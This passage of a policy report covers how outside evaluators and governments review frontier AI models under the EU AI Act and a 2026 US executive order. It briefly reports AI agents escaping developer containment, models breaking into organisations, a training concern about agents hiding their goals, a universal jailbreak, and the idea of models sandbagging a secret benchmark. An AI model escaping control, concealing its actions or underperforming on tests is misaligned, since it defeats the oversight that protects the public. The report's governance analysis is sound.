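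The chapter on safety gives outside evaluators much more than SB 53 does. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's most serious risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. Signatories also promise free access for some independent evaluators after launch, and agree not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. This comes close to the safe harbor that more than 200 researchers requested in 2024, but it covers only evaluators to whom the company has given access.

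Both exceptions could become loopholes. The company itself judges whether its new model is similar enough to the old one, and a search for an evaluator might well fail because few organisations have the staff to evaluate a frontier model at short notice. The obligation will have more effect as more evaluators become available.

Some of the experts' wording now has more authority than its voluntary status suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the firm commitment to use outsiders is in the code. A company that did not sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, could dispute her reading. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission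 that enforces these rules, seems to share it. The office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and asked developers about independent external evaluations in its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Advisers can still influence the code now that it is final, because it needs interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It combines a legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. It appeared 15 months after the code, so companies had already spent more than a year interpreting the commitment on their own.

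Checking compliance is harder than interpreting the text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use. The Commission plans to build its own capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, but The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that this capacity should be in operation only from 2027.

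### The scientific panel's power to raise an alert

The AI Act also created a permanent body of outside experts with a formal power that no US adviser described so far has. The scientific panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) describe the procedure:

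1. Panel members suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members if all 60 seats are full, votes for the alert.
3. The panel sends the AI Office the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
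4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company for changes, and the Commission can ultimately restrict or withdraw the model. If the AI Office decides to do none of this, it closes the alert.

The AI Office keeps a good deal of control over this process. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can pause them by asking for more information. The panel cannot demand a company's documents directly, so one of its members must ask the AI Office for them, with the backing of a third of the panel, and show that the work is impossible without them. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

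Alerts matter because other outsiders have few formal ways to complain about a general-purpose model. The Commission's public complaints tool does not cover the duties that apply to these models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Whistleblowers with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. An academic who discovers a dangerous capability is in neither group and would have to persuade the panel or go public.

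There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, 2026, mentions none. On December 4 a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The panel could still have sent an alert that wasn't made public, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not specifically mention alerts.

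Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full powers a year later. But recruiting the panel took almost a year, so it existed for only the last two months of that period.

So far the panel has had more influence through ordinary advice. The Commission called a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about AI models escaping their developers' control, and members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The panel probably had more influence on the content of these questions than on the decision to send them. Officials had already sent their first requests about safety in August,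 and Virkkunen said they had learned of some incidents from the press.

These questions may lead to formal proceedings against both companies, which Bloomberg's sources expect in December or January. However, the models were still in testing, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. If the companies contest this, a court may have to decide.

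The member states also influenced who could give this advice. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) reports that they pushed for national quotas. Zenner doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and wanted people with experience of evaluating frontier models. Every EU country got a member. On the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum of 48. The quotas may have kept out some stronger candidates, but the panel still includes several specialists of the kind Zenner wanted, such as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research.

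### Standing advisers in urgent cases

The US government has standing advisers too. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Under a 1972 law, such committees need a written charter and a balanced membership. They normally meet in public and announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead. This process suits questions such as which kinds of software an export rule should cover. In June 2026, however, the department acted about a day after Amazon's chief executive had spoken to officials, which is much shorter than the usual notice period for a committee meeting.

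No public account of the order mentions an advisory committee. The 1972 law would have allowed the government to consult Moussouris or her colleagues, since it permits closed sessions and shorter notice in exceptional cases, and officials can always call a single expert. But the government was not required to ask them, and officials reportedly distrusted Moussouris.

Standing bodies elsewhere have responded to urgent events, but over weeks or months. The EU's scientific panel held its special meeting 80 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published an assessment of the same incident after two months, which is fast for an international body. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that basic security practices had been overlooked. It also describes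 the panel's graver concern that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel released the text unedited to have it ready for a meeting of world leaders. That timing suited governments considering new rules, but it was much too late to inform any decision in July about shutting something down.

Choosing the experts before a crisis would remove much of the delay. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, Hungary has asked the EU for a team of independent evaluators who already have security clearance, and Finland and Estonia want an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents. Members of the EU panel have already declared their interests and signed confidentiality agreements. With a similar arrangement in Washington, two or three cleared specialists could have read Amazon's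 report overnight and told the Commerce Department whether weaker models could do the same things. Officials might still have issued the order, but they would have had an independent answer to the main technical question first.

### Openness, delay and unequal resources

Consultations leave a better public record than most other ways of influencing a release, such as private phone calls. Anyone can read what Meta told NTIA in 2024 or see who reviewed California's draft. The EU panel has to publish its members' declarations of interest. If the advice proves wrong, critics can find out who gave it and on what evidence.

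Consultation delays rules, and California took a year to get from the governor's request to a law. A rule has to be fairly general to stay relevant that long, which leaves companies to decide what it means. The EU code provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators partly because nobody in 2025 could say exactly what kind of access a model released in 2027 would require. More precise terms would have been easier to enforce, but they might already have been out of date when the AI Office gained its powers.

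Open calls for comment also favour people who are paid to answer them. A company with a policy team can write a detailed submission in 30 days, while an academic has to fit it around teaching. During the drafting of the EU code, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that AI developers got dedicated workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The workshops had a purpose, since only developers know in detail how they test their models. But the code would bind those developers, so they had an interest in keeping its terms loose.

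The EU has tried to balance commercial and non-commercial views in its Advisory Forum, a separate body that brings together industry, academia and civil society. Uuk reports that its members elected one co-chair to represent each side. This gives both sides a role in leading the forum, but it doesn't fund anyone's research. The scientific panel has a similar problem. Its members receive payment when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides none for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, which are the panel's most independent work.

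Governments also repeatedly consult the same few people. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage all reviewed California's draft and now sit on the EU panel. Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the EU code, and he co-chairs the UN panel. Their qualifications make them obvious choices. But when California, the EU and the UN reach similar conclusions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same experts advised all three.

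## Closed government review of individual models

The US government now reviews individual AI models in private, whereas anyone could comment on California's draft report or on the federal consultation about open weights. The government finished its framework for these reviews in August 2026 but has not published it. Participation is officially voluntary for developers, but in June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved, and released it to the public two weeks later.

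### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
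2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
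4. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

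The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the published text would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It stops officials from citing the section as a source of licensing power, but section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that thinks officials are running a licensing scheme cannot sue them for violating the disclaimer.

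### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

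OpenAI's own safety framework did not require the limit. In its tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI rated it below the framework's Critical threshold for hacking.

On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders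 and other users. It accepted the process because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

CAISI ran the government's tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval, and the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9.

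A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that the companies alone decide timing and scope.

The government still clearly influenced this release. On the day of the preview, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request. The testing's contribution is much less clear. CAISI might have found a serious flaw that OpenAI then fixed, or it might have confirmed what the company already knew while officials got used to the idea of a public launch.

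### Whether the review is really voluntary

The White House official was right about the order, which gives nobody the power to approve a model. But two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, Lutnick had forced Anthropic's best models off the market within hours, and OpenAI knew he could try to do the same to its models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Critics on the right agree that a licensing system now exists in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a licence.

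OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of export controls cannot fully explain its participation. It also describes that participation as voluntary. Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperating offers little protection against export controls. According to HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before the government imposed the controls.

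*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view, arguing that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous model. On that view, the order builds the benchmark first and leaves Congress to add the legal power. The benchmark would serve this purpose only if it measures danger well, which independent researchers can't check while it stays classified.

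### What outsiders could see

Outsiders learned about the GPT-5.6 review from OpenAI's announcements, anonymous sources and one White House statement:

| Part of the review | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI did it, with help from OpenAI's staff | The tests and their results |
| Standard | Officials compared the model with Mythos | The level of ability or safeguards they wanted |
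| First customers | About 20 companies | The full list and the reasons for approving each one |
| Changes to the release | Altman said there were many | What they were |
| Outcome | General release on July 9 | The evidence that satisfied officials |

CAISI can probably learn more about a model than most private testers can. Expanded government agreements with developers let CAISI examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. But shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Independent researchers could previously compare CAISI's published findings with their own.

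Secrecy also makes failures harder to explain. If a reviewed model later helps someone carry out an attack, outsiders will not know whether the government's tests missed the danger or whether officials saw it and accepted the risk.

### How outside advice gets in

Government testers have the most direct way to influence release decisions. CAISI's staff can examine a model themselves and talk to the engineers who built it, although CAISI has no authority to restrict a model. The order gives the formal decision about the threshold to the NSA. It does not name CAISI, and it mentions the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as someone for other agencies to consult. CAISI still did the work on GPT-5.6, perhaps because the framework was not ready.

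Officials have fought over which agency should lead the reviews. Hindustan Times reported that Cairncross and Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security, while others in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In April it had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. The choice of agency matters to outside researchers because CAISI, a civilian body, used to share findings with them, and intelligence agencies seldom do.

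Companies can talk directly to officials senior to the testers. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, and Amazon's chief executive had triggered the Fable 5 shutdown with two calls. OpenAI and other companies also lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several others. Forlini (2026) calls the document a draft, so these companies may have been able to ask for changes.

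Other experts can take part only by invitation. The order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so officials could show an academic the results and ask whether they are convincing. But it sets no criteria for choosing those researchers and no process for applying. Even Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, has had to argue from outside, publishing an essay in August that urged the government to create public, standardised testing tools.

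### Who has no way in

The order does not provide a way for anyone else to submit evidence. Under the framework, a university researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in an earlier version of a model has no office to write to, and neither does a small security firm that wants a restriction lifted. They may not know that a review is under way. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

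Some AI companies are also shut out. After the August 4 briefing, people in the industry worried that firms that officials had not invited would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Because the reviews are voluntary, the government could then miss a dangerous model from a developer that never signed up.

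According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access that let it find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5.

People without access can still try to reach officials through a company, the press, Congress or a court. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition that asked the White House to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that secrecy will probably reduce public trust in the government. Senate Democrats also wrote, and Fortune (2026) quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand calling the administration's approach "unfocused" and "ad hoc".

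### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government's strongest tool against a developer so far has been export law, but lawyers doubt that it covers a model like Fable 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented.

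The regulation the department cited also fits the case badly. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The department also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

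The main dispute is over what a user of a hosted model receives. Fable 5 runs on the company's servers, so users send requests and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. The rule that made the order cover foreigners inside the United States applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. If using Fable 5 is a service too, the department had no power to cut off foreign users living in the United States.

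One of the two main replies the government could make is that access to a model can leak technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with enough effort. By that logic, the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make every answer an export.

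The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. That could justify stopping Fable 5 from giving attack code to foreigners, but it doesn't obviously justify stopping a French accountant from using it to check a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein argues that to defend a complete ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the two uses. The legal question then depends on how much the bypass in Amazon's report exposed, which is the technical question Anthropic and officials disagreed about in June.

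In January 2026, before these events, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

Even as it eased the controls, the department still treated releasing the model to foreigners inside the country as an export. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 26, he wrote that they no longer needed a licence for exports "including deemed exports", the legal term for such releases (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Nothing in the letter suggests that the department doubted its authority, so other developers have to assume that it could use the same power again.

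### Public comment, free speech and the courts

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the notice and public comment that normally come before a regulation. The four House members who questioned Lutnick in June asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that export law sets out for identifying an emerging technology, or on what basis it could skip that process. They also asked what criteria it would use to restore public access, according to the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. The export bureau explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, but the department settled this one with Anthropic in private.

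The free speech argument has several versions. In a lawsuit filed on June 23, the company Legion Legaltech argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". US sanctions law protects such materials from government controls, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that export law lacks the same limit. Export rules do exempt already widely disseminated software, which might have helped Anthropic. Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for them should include free speech protections regardless.

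*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, by the blogger speechmap, objects to how Fable 5 came back. The Commerce Department reviewed the new safety classifier's thresholds in private, and no published standard governs what the classifier may block. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before anyone has heard it. The objection would be strongest if officials had dictated what the model must refuse, but Anthropic says it trained the classifier itself to block the technique in Amazon's report. Still, if the government can negotiate in secret over a model's answers about hacking, it could do the same with answers about politics, and users would have no good way to find out.

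Courts may never settle these questions. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but that is harder to prove. The government also withdrew the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, which may have left a judge with nothing to decide. A developer has little reason to spend years in court when it can negotiate its product back onto the market in weeks.

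### The case for speed and secrecy

If foreign hackers are about to use a powerful model, the government cannot wait for public comments. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that the cautious choice is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. On this view, customers lose some weeks of work if a shutdown is mistaken, but a mistaken delay could let attackers into hospitals or power stations. Officials also say they used export controls only after Anthropic had refused to cooperate.

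There are good reasons to keep some details secret too. A developer that knew the exact questions in the government's benchmark could train a model to do badly on them and escape the "covered" label. Attackers might use published results to choose which model to try first. Companies don't want competitors to see their customer lists.

These arguments support less secrecy than the government has maintained. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but points out that the government has published the thresholds in its export rules for decades. Companies could look up the encryption strength or processor speed that brought a product under the rules, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A threshold for AI would be harder to write because hacking ability has no simple unit like encryption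 key length. The government could still publish a description of the abilities that trigger a review and a limit on how long it may last.

Officials can write down their reasons even in an emergency. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government should have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so they would not have needed renewal, but Lutnick would have had to explain them in writing in June, when the evidence was in dispute.

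### The framework since August

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials reportedly acknowledged that it was not classified, but a spokesperson said this didn't mean everyone would get to see it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. It sued four agencies on September 1 and told the court that two of them had not acknowledged its request (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). It wanted the records quickly because Congress was about to decide whether to renew a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities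 that agencies launched in July under the same executive order, appears to depend on that law.

The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

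In a letter of October 30 the government withheld all 30 of the records it had found, 60 pages in total. It had to describe each one, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May 24, also seven pages long, is the record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework.
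- The other 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The emails run from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17. The government was still approving partners one list at a time ten weeks after OpenAI got approval, so the approvals were more than a stopgap until the framework was ready. The descriptions also suggest that developers propose the partners, since the government says it drew them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

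The government is withholding the framework partly under a national security exemption that applies only to properly classified records, and it warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But officials reportedly said in August that the framework was not classified. They may have classified it later, or the August description may have been wrong. A judge could examine the document privately and decide whether the exemption applies, but as of early November there was no sign of a ruling.

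### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with published rules, and members of both parties have introduced bills. De Mooy writes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Unlike the executive order, it would give outside auditors a place in the process. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees when it received a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress also cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems.

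Days before the June shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have the power to block a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

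The proposals differ mainly in what they would demand of the government and when:

| Approach | Before the government restricts a model | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | A private letter to the developer | Commerce decides when to lift them |
| Atlantic Council's proposal | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Congress sees the finding, and the order expires after 30 days unless renewed |
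| Center for American Progress' proposal | A temporary power granted by Congress | Disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proof to a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | The government has already had to persuade a judge |

Anthropic's draft would very probably have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown. Officials would have had to show a judge Amazon's report, and Anthropic could have answered that much weaker models did the same things. Outside researchers could have testified for either side and been questioned about their methods. Anthropic suffered most from the June order and has a clear interest in such a rule, but the rule would also protect its competitors and their customers.

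The drawback is that "imminent" and "catastrophic" are very demanding standards. Tests can show that a model is able to plan a devastating attack, but they rarely show that someone is about to use it for one. A court might therefore leave a dangerous model online until an attack was under way. If the developer hosted the model, it could still switch it off in time to limit the damage. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the government would have to prove its case before release, when there might be no attacker to identify, because a ruling after release would come too late.

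## Independence, conflicts of interest and answering for mistakes

Wrong advice from outside researchers can lead a company or government to restrict an AI model that is safe to release, or to release one that is dangerous. Which mistake an adviser is more likely to cause depends partly on who pays them, who gives them access to the model and what they gain from the decision. Few advisers face any formal penalty for being wrong.

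### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers. If the government was wrong to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic lost sales and security teams lost a defensive tool for almost three weeks. They know at once what they have lost, and some can contest the restriction, as Anthropic did by publishing tests of weaker models. But a false alarm is hard to prove, because nobody can observe whether a model would have caused harm while it is unavailable. The best evidence is usually that similar models are on the market and have not caused the harm people feared.

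A false reassurance about a model's safety mostly hurts people who had no say in its release, such as patients at a hospital that hackers attack with the model's help. The mistake can stay hidden for years because victims rarely learn which tools an attacker used. Someone may discover it by investigating an attack, running a later test or reading old logs. Anthropic learned from old logs that its models had broken into three organisations.

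A false alarm about a model's risks hurts its developer more than a false reassurance does, unless a court makes the developer pay for the damage. A tester who hopes for more work from that developer therefore has a reason to err towards calling the model safe. Officials may err the other way, because voters would blame them for a devastating attack but would hardly notice a model that came out a month late.

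Better access and more time reduce both errors. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they can examine a model's internals, and less likely to exaggerate one if they can rerun their tests.

### What each kind of outsider stands to gain

| Outsider | Who pays | Who grants access | Possible gain | Usual penalty for an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
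| Paid tester | The developer | The developer | More contracts | Damaged reputation |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Donors, sometimes governments | The developer | Continued access and more donations | Damaged reputation |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, by agreement | Standing with ministers and companies | Political criticism, if the findings become public |
| Security firm | Its own customers | Often nobody, beyond an ordinary account | Better tools, or more demand for protection | Damaged reputation |
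| Investor that is also a customer and competitor | Itself | The developer, through business contracts | A return on its stake, or an advantage for its own models | A loss on its investment |

Paid testers have the plainest conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes other ties. A tester may hope to work for the company later, or may hold shares from an earlier job at an AI company, which staff often cannot sell for some time. The paper cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives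 bias results in management's favour. Still, a hired tester can deliver bad news. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI later had Apollo test GPT-5.5, so the advice evidently did not shut Apollo out of the industry.

Nonprofits can avoid depending on AI companies for money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free model access. It can afford to refuse because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AVERI, a newer nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, also refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but it accepts free model access from six companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

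Both groups still depend on companies for access, and METR has been unusually frank about the compromises this involves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. None of them could veto the final report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed these removals only where it thought they mattered to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

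Government institutes do not need developers' money. UK AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But like CAISI, it depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked one report could refuse the next test. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting AI investment or keeping useful hacking tools for their intelligence agencies. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to an early plan for officials and industry executives to design the US reviews together, because the companies under review would help set the terms.

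Security firms can gain whether a model is released or restricted. Firms that use Fable 5 to find flaws in their customers' software want it to be available, while firms that sell protection against AI-enabled attacks may do better if customers are frightened. Many signatories of the June letter relied on AI models at work, so they had a reason to want the controls lifted.

Amazon had conflicting interests when it warned officials about Fable 5, because it was a major investor in Anthropic and resold its models, but also competed with it. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which interests weighed more, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems. Rivals have skills and computing power that most outsiders lack, but each benefits if the other's launch is delayed. They might also test each other leniently to avoid harsh treatment in return.

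A developer can also influence what evaluators learn by controlling its own staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators who depend on candid interviews would learn less.

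### Four levels of assurance

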